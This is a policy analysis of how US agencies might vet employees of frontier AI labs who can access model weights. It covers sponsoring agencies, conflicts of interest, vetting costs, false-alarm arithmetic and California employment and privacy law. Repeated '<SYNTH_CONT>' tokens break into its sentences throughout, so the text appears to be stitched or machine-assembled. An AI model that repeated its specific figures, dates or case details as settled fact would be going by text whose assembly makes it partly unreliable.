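The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency could handle the most cases. It has carried out most federal background investigations since 2019, when it took over the work from the Office of Personnel Management. But it investigates at the request of agencies and cleared contractors, and a lab with no classified work is neither. *Security clearance investigations* (2017), a provision of the U.S. Code, lets the Pentagon speed up investigations for contractors' staff whose sensitive duties are critical to national security. It covers only investigations needed for a security clearance, so it would not apply to an engineer who guards model weights but needs no clearance, even one whose duties are critical.

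The FBI is better placed to recognise a suspected spy because it leads counterintelligence work inside the United States, and its checks on pathogen researchers already include classified files. Congress passed a law for those checks but has passed no equivalent for AI. The FBI also investigates crimes, so researchers might be less candid about the things a vetting officer most needs to know, such as drug use or an undeclared payment, for fear that their answers would reach a criminal investigator.

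The Director of National Intelligence and the head of OPM mostly write rules for other agencies. Agencies use the clearance process to decide who may see classified information or hold a sensitive position (GAO, 2025). A sensitive position is a government job whose holder could seriously harm national security, so a researcher at a private lab does not hold one.

In 2018 Congress ordered these two officials to set up a Trusted Information Provider Program, through which agencies and their industry partners would share background information. Congress also required the programme to let government investigators use some of what private employers learn while hiring. This could spare investigators from repeating a lab's reference checks. But the programme covers national security positions and positions of trust, and most lab staff hold neither.

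OPM may soon gain experience of vetting AI researchers. The June memorandum told it to start work on a reserve of outside experts who could help the government, which Horizon describes as a "vetted pool". A lab researcher who joined would presumably have to pass some kind of government check. But OPM would be checking the researcher's fitness for government work and would have no obvious reason to tell the lab what it found.

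### Agencies that know the labs

The June memorandum gives the NSA's AI Security Center a leading role in the partnerships that may include help with vetting. According to Horizon, the center belongs to a part of the NSA that helps defence contractors resist foreign hackers. Its staff therefore know how spies attack companies, but deciding whether an employee is trustworthy is a different task.

A week after that memorandum, Trump set out the NSA director's powers over the government's most sensitive computer networks in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The director may issue emergency directives about those networks, including those a company runs for an agency, and may collaborate with the private sector. But the directives go to agency heads and concern the operation of government systems, so they would not let the NSA decide who may work on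 a lab's own servers.

The Department of Energy has far more experience with private scientists. It grants clearances for nuclear weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act, and its national laboratories' supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, Horizon reports. Its three weapons laboratories also have deep expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which would help it decide which AI work is most sensitive. The department would be a natural sponsor for AI company staff who help test a model on nuclear secrets, but it would have no similar basis for vetting those who train their company's commercial models.

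The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is probably the civilian office that knows the labs best. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments and had voluntary agreements with every major US frontier lab, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that its staff can look for national security risks. But the center tests models rather than people, and it lacks permanent legal standing.

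The Commerce Department's export control bureau has more legal power, and its use of that power affected Anthropic's foreign employees in June. But its licences would not cover the labs' American staff.

### The Homeland Security clearance programme

DHS has helped clear private workers who protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants, since 2006. When the government has classified evidence of a threat to a power grid, someone at the power company needs clearance to hear it. In the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Transcript* (2023), Alaina Clark of CISA, the department's cyber defence agency, said this access had been vital before and during Russia's invasion of Ukraine because cleared staff could learn what the government was seeing and adjust their companies' defences.

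The programme now operates under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which also covers state, local and tribal officials. In 2013 Obama told DHS to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies, giving priority to companies where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. Congress authorised the programme by statute in 2015.

#### Who qualifies

According to CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), a private worker can qualify by belonging to an industry council that works with the government to protect a sector, or by having a job that involves protecting infrastructure. The worker must also have a need to know. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists 16 designated sectors. AI is not one of them, but information technology is, and a frontier lab could plausibly belong in that sector.

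The Secretary of Homeland Security could let lab employees apply for clearances without a new law, even if their lab did not fit any infrastructure sector. The U.S. Code's *Clearances* requires the secretary to open the application process to infrastructure owners and operators, and to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate".

A federal employee, not the company, must nominate each person and justify the clearance in writing, and a senior official must approve it, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*. A security specialist collects the nominee's Social Security number only after that approval, and then starts the same long questionnaire that a defence contractor's engineer would fill in. The clearance is normally no higher than Secret, but an agency can grant a higher one if it decides that a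 particular person has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for more sensitive information. All other agencies must accept the clearance.

In 2015, Obama's Executive Order 13691 added a related route for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether their staff are eligible for clearances, and share relevant classified information with them. DHS also takes on much of the work a company's own security officer would otherwise do. This could help a small lab that wants warnings about foreign hackers but has nobody who knows the clearance rules.

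#### How many people it covers

About 7,800 people held clearances sponsored by DHS in July 2024, 90 percent of them at the Secret level, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2024). That total includes state and local officials and private workers, and DHS gave no separate figure for the private workers. CISA expected about 550 nominations a year from the private sector, down from an earlier estimate of 660. CISA ran its side of the process with the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees.

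Vetting AI staff would strain a programme of this size. If six labs each nominated 100 people, the number of private nominations that year would more than double. The labs would probably need fewer checks after the first year, but they hire quickly and would want answers before new employees start.

State and local police and officials have already faced delays in getting clearances. In 2023 one committee member said that the wait for a Secret clearance had grown from a couple of months to a year. A New York police official said that people nominated in January or February still had not received their questionnaires by September. DHS replied that it had a workload but no backlog, because it did not use the Pentagon's investigators. It later acknowledged 215 waiting cases from its intelligence office, which it had cut to fewer than 20 by July 2024.

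The improvement may not have lasted. In July 2026 a DHS official described a Texas police officer on a child exploitation task force who had been waiting eight months for a clearance, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The committee identified the clearance process as a significant problem but left it for a later phase of work. It had nine vacant seats for non-federal members and no member from CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year, Horizon reports.

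#### Why it would not cover most lab staff

The main legal obstacle would remain even with more money and investigators. Obama's 2010 order keeps the usual conditions of government ownership and need for access, and agencies must check periodically that each person still has that need. A lab's head of security who receives classified warnings about Chinese hackers can meet these conditions, but an engineer who never attends a classified briefing cannot, even one who can copy the lab's weights and might be a much greater risk.

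DHS could try to get around this by briefing the engineers too. Foreign spies may well try to recruit people with access to model weights, so an official could argue in good faith that a few dozen of these engineers need a classified warning about how the spies operate. The argument would be much weaker for a thousand researchers, especially if an unclassified talk would be enough.

DHS has been reducing the number of people with unnecessary clearances. By July 2024 it had found more than 750 who no longer seemed to need theirs. If a lab used briefings as a pretext for background checks, its staff could lose their clearances in a similar review, which would end the government's continuing checks on them.

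### A sponsor with other interests

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a lab might not want its customer to vet its employees. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, trace the dispute to two limits in Anthropic's contract, which did not allow the military to use the company's model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes".

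When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other AI companies. SecureWorld dates the designation to March 2026 and reports that a federal judge later called it "Orwellian". The disagreement was about who controls a deployed AI system and what the military may do with it, not about whether Anthropic's engineers were spies.

The Pentagon's background investigators and the NSA both answer to the department that was in a dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had already been vetting those engineers, officials could have delayed new checks until Anthropic accepted their terms, or treated an engineer's objections to autonomous weapons as a sign of unreliability. Neither Nguyen and Horowitz nor SecureWorld describes the Pentagon doing anything like this. But even the possibility could weaken a lab's position in negotiations, since a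 company whose staff lost their approval might have to stop work on its best model.

A department that urgently needs a lab's new model might approve an engineer it has doubts about to avoid delaying the model. It would have less reason to hurry the checks for a rival lab that sold it nothing. Two researchers with similar records could then get different results because of their employers' contracts.

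The June memorandum could make the position of a lab in dispute even less secure. Agency heads can exempt a company from the memorandum's rule on ending contracts, but for no more than a year. The White House gives sharing threat intelligence as one possible reason for an exemption, but does not mention vetting. A lab whose staff were vetted under a defence contract might therefore have to rely on temporary exemptions, while foreign spies remained just as interested in those staff.

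#### The tester as vetter

The NSA has a second interest in the labs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models. A lab waiting for the NSA to vet its recruits might hesitate to refuse the agency access to a model. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models instead. The case for civilian control seems at least as strong for vetting people.

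CAISI would avoid the military connection, but it also tests models and is exposed to political disputes. SecureWorld reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. If the White House can remove a director over links to a lab, that lab may reasonably doubt that CAISI would vet its staff impartially.

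Other agencies have milder conflicts. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memo calls on the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, among others, to build close relationships with AI companies and get their models sooner. DHS is also helping to develop a test of models' hacking abilities, but its larger difficulty is probably its role in immigration enforcement. A foreign researcher might be unwilling to give DHS a full list of relatives, trips and past addresses if another part of the department could use it in a visa case.

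An agency with no interest in AI would be hard to find and might know too little to do the job. A more realistic safeguard would be to separate the people who vet staff from those who buy or test models. The agency could also promise a decision by a fixed date and bar its contract negotiators from seeing individual results. These rules would not stop a determined political leader, but they would make quiet pressure harder.

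### One sponsor or several?

A single sponsor would be much simpler for the labs. The June memorandum gives four officials responsibility for the partnerships and asks agencies only to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable". Without a lead agency, one lab might get help from the NSA and another from the Department of Energy, under different rules. A researcher who moved between the two labs might have to go through vetting again.

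DHS already has trouble coordinating its own clearance programme with other departments. In January 2026 Rich Dejausserand, who oversees the programme, described a "significant disconnect" between DHS and the departments of Energy and Treasury, according to the National Archives' *Transcript State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee* (2026). Energy was nominating people without a clear policy on who could make nominations. Treasury wanted DHS to pay for clearances, although the two had no agreement about it. Dejausserand said the system was "not broken", but a lab trying to fill a job would probably be less willing to tolerate such problems.

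A single sponsor could still share the work with other agencies. The pathogen programme already separates the FBI's search from the final decision. An official who took no part in the investigation may be more willing to see that a suspicion is weak. The separation also makes it harder for one agency to punish a lab by inventing a reason to refuse its employees.

The Department of Homeland Security has protected nominees' privacy by keeping investigation files from the office that handled nominations. According to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018), a separate security office managed the case and told the nominations office only whether it had granted the clearance. The officials who worked with a company every day therefore did not learn about its employees' debts or medical problems from the investigation.

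Separation also slows cases down, because they must pass between agencies, and it lets each agency blame the other when a case goes wrong. The decision-maker also depends on the investigator to pass on the right information. A gap in this kind of information-sharing led to the TSA's failure to identify airport workers with terrorism-related codes. An AI programme would need to require the FBI to explain a serious suspicion to the deciding official, even if the FBI cannot tell the lab.

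The most promising arrangement is probably for DHS to sponsor the vetting and for the FBI to search its own files. A DHS office with no role in immigration or AI testing could then assess the findings. CAISI could help identify the most sensitive jobs without seeing anyone's personal history. The Pentagon and the NSA could supply intelligence about suspected spies but would have no vote on individual cases. DHS couldn't start right away because it would first need many more staff.

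### What would need a new law?

The president could do a lot without Congress. An executive order could name a lead agency, separate investigators from decision-makers and set deadlines for both. DHS could start clearing more of the labs' security chiefs under its existing powers, if they had a real need for classified briefings. Agencies could also train a willing lab's security team or warn it about foreign recruiters' methods.

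It is less certain that an agency could vet a willing lab's ordinary researchers. The June memorandum lets officials offer such help, but they would still need authority to search each kind of record, and money that Congress had made available for the purpose. The FBI would probably need a new law to run the same criminal record check for AI labs as it does for pathogen laboratories. An agency would probably also need a new law to charge the labs and keep the fees.

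Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to make vetting compulsory at every frontier lab, including those with no government contracts, or to make one agency's rejection of a staff member binding on every lab. Export controls could achieve part of this for foreign staff, but not for Americans.

An executive order could separate the agencies' roles, but a later president could quickly reverse it. Congress could protect labs more firmly by writing the separation into law, forbidding officials to use vetting results in contract disputes, and requiring the sponsor to treat all labs alike. It could also give CAISI a permanent basis in law. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon would have good reason to want those protections before it handed over its employees' names.

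## How would a vetting service work, and what would it cost?

The government has not published a design for the vetting help it offered in June, so the service described here is hypothetical. It is based on existing federal checks and assumes a willing lab and a civilian sponsor such as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

### From the lab's list to the lab's decision

The lab would first choose which jobs need a government check. It should base this on what people can do on its systems rather than on their titles. The sponsor would review the list, mainly to stop the lab from listing every employee.

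Each person on the list would then receive a consent form. It should explain which records the agency will search, who will see the result, how long the agency will keep the file and what happens to anyone who refuses. Consent means little if refusal leads to dismissal, so the lab would need to offer an alternative, such as a transfer to work that doesn't involve the model weights.

Staff who agree to vetting would fill in a questionnaire and give fingerprints. Paperwork errors would delay some cases. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, shows that investigators rejected 2.9 percent of cases between April and June for faults such as missing fingerprints. These cases took an average of 12.5 days to fix.

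The agency would run its quickest automated searches first. Federal employers already use such searches to decide whether a recruit can start before the full investigation ends. In the same quarter, that decision took about 24 days for high-risk jobs. A lab could use an early result to give a new engineer supervised access, with a second person approving every operation on the weights.

The agency would send its result to a small security office at the lab, which would then grant, limit or refuse access. The office would also have to tell the agency when someone left or changed jobs. Otherwise the government would keep checking the records of people who no longer had access to the weights.

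### What the government can see

A commercial screening firm mostly searches by name in the records that courts and states have opened to it. GAO reported in 2015 that private firms struggled to get complete records, partly because some states did not let them search. The FBI runs a national index that links fingerprints to criminal records from every state. In *The Attorney General's Report on Criminal History Background Checks* (2006), the Department of Justice explained that fingerprints make a check less likely to blame someone for the crimes of a stranger with the same name, or to miss the record of someone who gives a false name.

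The FBI's files have gaps too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Criminal History Record Information for Non-criminal Justice Purposes* (2024), an earlier Justice Department analysis found that half of the FBI's records did not show how the case ended, although newer records were more complete. An arrest with no recorded outcome may have ended in an acquittal, so the agency should ask the court before counting the arrest against anyone.

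Counterintelligence files, which no commercial firm can search, would probably matter more to a lab than criminal records. They might include an intercepted message in which a foreign intelligence officer names a contact at the lab. But people can also be named in these files because they were witnesses or reported a suspicious approach.

### Who may receive FBI records?

Congress has given private employers access to the FBI's criminal records one industry at a time. The U.S. Code's *Funds for exchange of identification records* lets the FBI exchange records with federally insured banks to protect the banks' security. The Department of Justice lists similar federal authority for the nursing home, securities, nuclear energy and private security industries. AI labs have no such authority, although the department acknowledged in 2006 that some unregulated private jobs may carry more risk than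 the regulated ones.

A state can also get access to the FBI's criminal records by passing a law that requires checks for a type of work, if the Attorney General approves the law. State officials then decide who is suitable. States had about 1,200 such laws in 2006, for workers including taxi drivers and nursery staff. California could presumably pass one for people with access to model weights. Its officials would see criminal records but not counterintelligence files, and New York would need its own law to cover a lab's staff there.

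The president may also be able to give DHS access to FBI criminal records by executive order, if the order had a sound basis in existing law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dissemination of criminal history record information* allows the FBI to share these records with federal agencies that a statute or an executive order has authorised to receive them. But the FBI can cut off an agency that passes the records outside the government departments entitled to them. DHS could therefore probably advise a lab against giving someone access, but could not send the lab that person's criminal record.

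Federal background investigators have a broader power to demand criminal records from police and courts, but the U.S. Code limits it to purposes such as access to classified information, sensitive national security jobs, military service and positions of public trust. Vetting an engineer at a private lab falls under none of these. The same statute lets agencies use the records for other national security purposes only if the law authorises it.

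In 2006 the Justice Department asked Congress to let private employers check applicants' fingerprints against FBI records, with the applicant's consent and a chance to correct mistakes. It also wanted the Attorney General to be able to add organisations where this would promote national security. The department warned that access for every employer was "at best, many years away", because the FBI's system also had to serve the police and national security agencies. A scheme for a few hundred people at each frontier lab would avoid most of that problem.

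### What should the lab be told?

Suppose a check finds that an engineer receives regular payments from an overseas company, and the FBI suspects that a foreign intelligence service controls the company. The agency could send the lab the full file, a recommendation with reasons, or a recommendation alone.

With the full file, the lab could judge whether the payments matter to the engineer's job. Many private employers told the Justice Department that they wanted to make such judgments themselves rather than have an agency apply inflexible rules. But the file might expose an informant, and the lab would have to protect a detailed account of the engineer's private life. California's disclosure rules for background reports could also cause trouble. Just Security recounts that Tom Lyons told senators a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a job candidate.

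If the vetting service gave reasons for its recommendation, it might write, "No unsupervised access to the weights, because of undeclared foreign income." The lab could then ask the engineer about the money. An honest engineer might be able to explain it in an afternoon, but a spy would learn that the government had noticed the payments.

Khawam and Schnabel would have the government send the lab only a recommendation and withhold counterintelligence information. This would protect the FBI's sources and keep private details from the lab, but the lab would have to act on the recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

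The same bare warning could mean that the engineer has gambling debts, that a foreign service may have recruited her, or that someone has confused her with another person. The lab might help her with the debts, and she could quickly correct a mistaken identity. If the FBI suspected recruitment, it might want the lab to avoid alerting her. A lab that cannot tell these cases apart will probably cut off her access in all of them, because that is safest for the lab. Her manager could not honestly explain the decision to her, and she would have little information to use in an appeal.

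The agency could give reasons unless intelligence is involved. But labs would soon realise that a recommendation without reasons meant suspected spying. To avoid revealing its suspicions, the agency would have to withhold reasons in some ordinary cases too, which would be unfair to the people vetted in those cases.

The advice would probably work better if it were precise about access. A lab told that "she may work on the weights only with a second person present" would know exactly what to do without being told why. The SL5 standard already requires two people to approve every operation on the weights, so a lab that followed it could apply this restriction without drawing much attention to her.

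### The bill for a lab of 4,000 people

This example uses an imaginary lab with 4,000 employees, 400 of whom can access the model weights. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon's background investigation agency, publishes a price list for other federal agencies. The prices below come from DCSA (2025) and took effect on 1 October 2026.

The table compares a search of government records with a full "Tier 5" investigation, the kind used for Top Secret access. It assumes half of the 400 people need enquiries abroad. The adjudication price is an estimate, equal to the extra amount Pentagon customers pay when DCSA also makes the decision.

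| Item | Price per person | Record search for 400 | Full investigation for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprint check, FBI investigation files, immigration check and processing fee | $51 | $20,400 | Not ordered separately |
| Screening for foreign risk | $74 | $29,600 | $29,600 |
| Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 | None | $2,356,000 |
| Enquiries abroad, for 200 people | $990 | None | $198,000 |
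| Adjudication | $350 | Not included | $140,000 |
| First year of continuous vetting | $83.40 | $33,360 | $33,360 |
| **Total** | | **$83,360** | **$2,756,960** |

The full investigation costs about $6,900 a person. The record search costs about $210, not including the staff needed to read the results. Fully investigating all 4,000 employees would cost about $27.6 million. The lab's costs would fall sharply after the first year, because it would mostly be paying for continuous vetting and for vetting new hires.

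Labs cannot buy these services directly. DCSA requires an agreement with another government agency and, with few exceptions, will not start work until that agency has committed the money. The sponsoring agency would therefore have to order and pay for the checks, then recover the cost from the lab if the law allowed it.

DCSA could probably absorb the extra cases. In written testimony to Congress, Overbaugh (2026) put the agency's yearly volume at 142,800 Top Secret investigations, so ten labs of this size would add less than 3 percent. The agency's queue fell to a record low of about 100,000 cases in January but was back up to 121,000 in the quarter that ended in June.

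Waiting for an investigation could cost the lab more than the investigation itself. According to the Performance Accountability Council, high-risk investigations took an average of 82 days between April and June, or 67 days excluding the slowest tenth. If a new engineer costs the lab $500,000 a year and is a quarter less productive without access to the weights, the lab would lose about $28,000 over 82 days, roughly four times the cost of the investigation. Existing staff could keep their access while they waited, so this loss would apply mainly to new hires.

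### Can AI shorten the wait?

In June, DCSA said AI could cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours", though a human would still make the decision. Mark Nehmer, one of the agency's analytics and innovation chiefs, did not say which AI systems it would use, DiMolfetta reported. Nehmer estimated that a defence procurement overhaul would require DCSA to process some 43,000 clearance requests a year, so extra work may take up some of the time saved.

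The 82-day average is from the same quarter as Nehmer's remarks, so AI had not yet reduced whole investigations to hours. Automation has helped more with simple cases. By June, 39 federal agencies used a service that automatically adjudicates less complex cases, which the council says gets people to work weeks faster. Fewer AI researchers are likely to count as simple cases, because many have studied, worked or grown up in several countries. An investigator may still have to wait for a foreign university to answer a letter, even though software can search a database in seconds.

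Cheaper and faster checks would also tempt labs to vet more people. The checks would then flag more innocent employees unless they also became more accurate.

### How many innocent people would a check flag?

The answer depends on how many spies there are and how often the check is wrong. Nobody outside government seems to have reliable figures for either, so the numbers here are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

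Suppose one of the 400 people is a spy. The full investigation flags half of all spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people. It would flag about 20 of the 399 innocent employees and have an even chance of flagging the spy. Across many such labs, that comes to 40 innocent people flagged for each spy caught. The general formula is:

innocent people flagged per spy caught = (innocent people × false-alarm rate) ÷ (spies × detection rate)

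The next table keeps the detection rate at one half and changes the other two assumptions.

| How common are spies? | 5% of innocent people flagged | 1% of innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 40 innocent people per spy caught | 8 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 400 | 80 |

If the only spy is among the 400 employees who can reach the weights, vetting all 4,000 employees instead of just those 400 would flag about 200 innocent people rather than 20 (second row). The lab would be no more likely to catch the spy. This is a strong reason to keep the list of vetted roles short.

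Cutting false alarms also helps more than catching more spies. If the investigation caught every spy but still flagged 5 percent of innocent people, the figure of 40 would fall only to 20. Reducing false alarms to 1 percent instead would bring it down to 8.

In the first example, a flagged employee has about a 1 in 41 chance of being the spy, so it would be absurd to dismiss everyone flagged but reasonable to interview them. DCSA charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview and $90 for processing, so following up 20 people would cost about $25,000. If the interviews cleared nine in ten of the innocent people and missed one in five of the flagged spies, the number of innocent people flagged for each spy would fall from 40 to 5. That would work only if the interviewers learned something new. If the first check flagged someone because her parents live in Shanghai, and the interviewer worried about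 the same thing, the interview would repeat the first check's mistake.

A record search would probably raise fewer false alarms than a full investigation but miss more spies. If it flagged 0.5 percent of innocent people and one spy in ten, it would flag about two innocent employees at the imaginary lab and cost roughly $830,000 per spy caught. Each additional spy caught by the full investigation would cost about $6.7 million, or about $67 million if spies were ten times rarer. A lab that had spent several hundred million dollars training a model might accept even the higher price, provided that catching the spy prevented the theft.

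## What do employment and privacy laws allow?

A California lab may closely vet the people it trusts with model weights. It can ask about foreign income, call former colleagues and, for these jobs, check debts. The law mostly regulates how the lab does this. The lab must usually tell the person, get consent and let them read what an outside firm reports. The law bans a few practices, including routine lie-detector tests and rejecting people because of where they were born.

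Many of these laws have exceptions for national security or for checks that the government requires. Few of these exceptions would apply to a lab that volunteered for government vetting, because they depend on a legal duty, a government contract or classified information. The help offered in the June memorandum does not by itself involve any of these.

### When a lab hires an outside firm

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a business that sells information about people reports to an employer on someone's character, reputation or way of life, as well as their credit. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, the lab must first tell the applicant that it may obtain a report, in a document that contains nothing else, and get her written permission. It must also give her a copy of the report before rejecting her even partly because of it.

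The same duty can apply when an employee keeps her job but loses access. Staff of the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, concluded in *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) that an employee suffers an "adverse action" if she misses an assignment because a report led to the loss of her security clearance, even if her pay stays the same. By that reasoning, a lab that ends an engineer's access to model weights because of a firm's report must show her the report first.

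Littler's *FACT and How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations* explains that the Act exempts employers from giving notice before they investigate suspected misconduct or compliance with the law or their own written policies. A lab that suspects an engineer of copying files can therefore bring in investigators without telling her. If the lab then punishes her, it must give her a summary of the investigators' findings but need not name their sources.

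The Act's national security exception is much narrower. It lets a federal agency withhold the report until an investigation ends, but only when the agency is using the report for its own employment decision. The investigation must also concern access to classified information or the loss of that information. The U.S. Congress set a similar limit in 1998 when it allowed agencies to conceal that they had received a report.

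A federal vetting service might fall under the Act. The U.S. Code counts government agencies as "persons", and the Act covers any person who regularly assembles information about people for third parties in return for fees. The FTC's staff thought the federal personnel office was exempt because it sent its files to other agencies. But a private lab is a third party, and the service would probably need to charge the lab a fee.

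The staff also exempted state agencies that check records as part of a job their legislature gave them, so a court might exempt a federal service on similar grounds. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that people can sue federal agencies under the Act. Ideally, Congress would decide whether the Act covers a federal vetting service before any agency starts sending recommendations to labs.

### California's stricter law

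California passed its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) in 1975, when state officials considered the federal law inadequate. According to the California Supreme Court in *Connor v. First Student, Inc.* (2018), ICRAA originally covered information about character only if it came from personal interviews. Since 1998 it has covered such information "obtained through any means", which would include a database search for ties to a foreign army.

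California's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* gives applicants more rights than federal law does, and they cannot waive them. The lab must name the firm investigating the applicant and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. If she ticks a box requesting the report, the lab must give her a copy within three business days of receiving it, even if she gets the job. She can also inspect the firm's file on her, although the firm can generally keep its human sources secret unless she sues.

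ICRAA also limits what the firm may report. The firm must omit most adverse information that is more than seven years old, so a report written today could not include a suspicious foreign payment from 2018. The limit does not apply if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look for older records, but an offer of voluntary help does not count as a requirement. If an acquaintance says something damaging in an interview, the firm must try to confirm it with a second source unless the acquaintance is the best possible source.

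Mistakes in background-check paperwork can be expensive for employers. In *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc.* (2026), a job applicant received a 14-page disclosure that listed six screening firms instead of naming the one Walmart would use. She sued even though she got the job. The California Court of Appeal held that a person whose rights under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) have been violated can recover $10,000 without showing any further injury.

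The Supreme Court of California declined to review that decision in April, according to its *Results from the petition conference 4/29/26* (2026). JD Supra's *New Court of Appeal Rulings Find Actual Damages Not Required to Litigate* (2026) reports that another appeal court ruled the same way. A lab that used a defective form for 400 people would owe $4 million plus legal fees if each of them sued and won. That outcome is less likely because the fixed sum is not available in class actions.

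A separate California law restricts employers' use of credit reports, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) notes an exception for jobs with access to proprietary or confidential information. A lab could use the exception to check the debts of an engineer who guards the model weights, but would find it harder to justify checking a cook's.

### Criminal records

Under California's Fair Chance Act, most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. If a lab then finds a conviction, it must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. Before withdrawing the offer, it must identify the conviction in writing, provide any report it used and give the applicant at least five business days to reply. State rules extend this process to existing employees whose records an employer reviews because of a new policy,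 so a lab that started vetting its current staff would have to follow it too.

San Francisco goes further for jobs in the city. Employers there generally may not consider a conviction more than seven years old, counted from sentencing. If someone sentenced in 2026 for stealing trade secrets applied to a San Francisco lab in 2034, the lab would normally have to disregard the conviction. Both city and state law also generally bar employers from considering arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

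CalChamber's *Obtaining a Background Check and Investigation by Employers* warns that these rules also apply to checks run by the lab's own staff. The Fair Chance Act exempts jobs for which the law requires the employer to run a criminal check, and the city's ordinance does not apply where it conflicts with state or federal law. A compulsory federal programme would therefore greatly change the lab's duties, while a voluntary one would leave them in place.

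A voluntary programme could even prevent a lab from performing those duties. If an agency advised against hiring someone because of a conviction but gave no reason, the lab could not identify the conviction or assess its relevance. The agency would need to tell the lab when its advice was based on a criminal record, or leave criminal record checks to the lab.

California employers also generally may not ask applicants about past cannabis use or penalise employees for using it away from work. The law exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, but a lab that copied the government's whole clearance questionnaire for its own vetting would be illegally asking about cannabis.

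### Privacy

Californians have a right to privacy under the state constitution and can enforce it against private companies. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the Supreme Court of California ruled against college athletes who had challenged drug tests, and set out what a person must show: a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that privacy. A company can still win by showing that it had a good enough reason for the invasion.

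A lab could make a strong case for asking the custodians of its model weights about undeclared foreign income. It would have more trouble justifying asking them about marriage counselling, or giving 4,000 people the same financial questionnaire. Courts also consider whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The state constitution limits what the lab demands and how it uses the answers, even though it does not bind a federal agency. An agency's questions raise separate issues under the US Constitution.

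The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered job applicants and employees since January 2023. It requires a large company to tell people what personal information it collects and why, and to collect no more than is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose. Citizenship and immigration status count as sensitive information. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete what the company holds, but the company can refuse to delete information it reasonably needs for security. From January 2027, companies that let software largely replace human judgement in hiring decisions must also follow new state rules on notice and explanation.

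The right to see personal information matters most for counterintelligence. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that this right extends to inferences a company draws about someone. An engineer could therefore have a right to see an internal note that she "may be open to pressure through her family". The Act allows some exceptions, for instance to protect trade secrets or cooperate with the police over a suspected crime, but none specifically for counterintelligence. It does not apply to federal agencies, but a recommendation that an agency sent to the lab would probably become personal information that the lab held.

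### Lie detectors

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requesting a lie-detector test, causing someone to take one or using the result, even if the person consents. A lab could not avoid the ban by asking a federal agency to test its staff, because the lab would still be causing them to take the test.

The government may test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes, including people who work for the Pentagon, the FBI and the main intelligence agencies. This exception doesn't cover lab employees who do no such work. A private employer can also request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The employer must first explain those grounds in writing. A lab could use this exception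 after finding that someone had copied its weights, but not to screen applicants.

### Does ICRAA prevent counterintelligence checks?

Lyons told senators that ICRAA "in effect" prevents companies from assessing employees for foreign influence, because candidates can read the report. Disclosure could help a spy. If she learned that a firm was examining her foreign contacts, she could prepare a story, and the finished report would show her what the firm had missed.

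But ICRAA does not forbid the assessment, and its main duties apply only when the employer uses an outside reporting agency. Section 1786.55 of the California Civil Code does not change existing law on employers' own background investigations, with one exception for public records. Under section 1786.53, a lab that finds a record of an arrest, conviction, lawsuit, tax lien or unpaid judgment must give the person a copy within seven days, unless she has waived that right. Even if she has, the lab must give her a copy if it takes action against her because of the record.

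The federal Act does not cover in-house checks either. J. J. Keller's *Fair Credit Reporting Act defining coverage* gives the examples of an employer contacting a former employer or a police agency directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired people from the intelligence agencies, so they could do some of this work without an outside firm. A start-up with no security staff would find that much harder.

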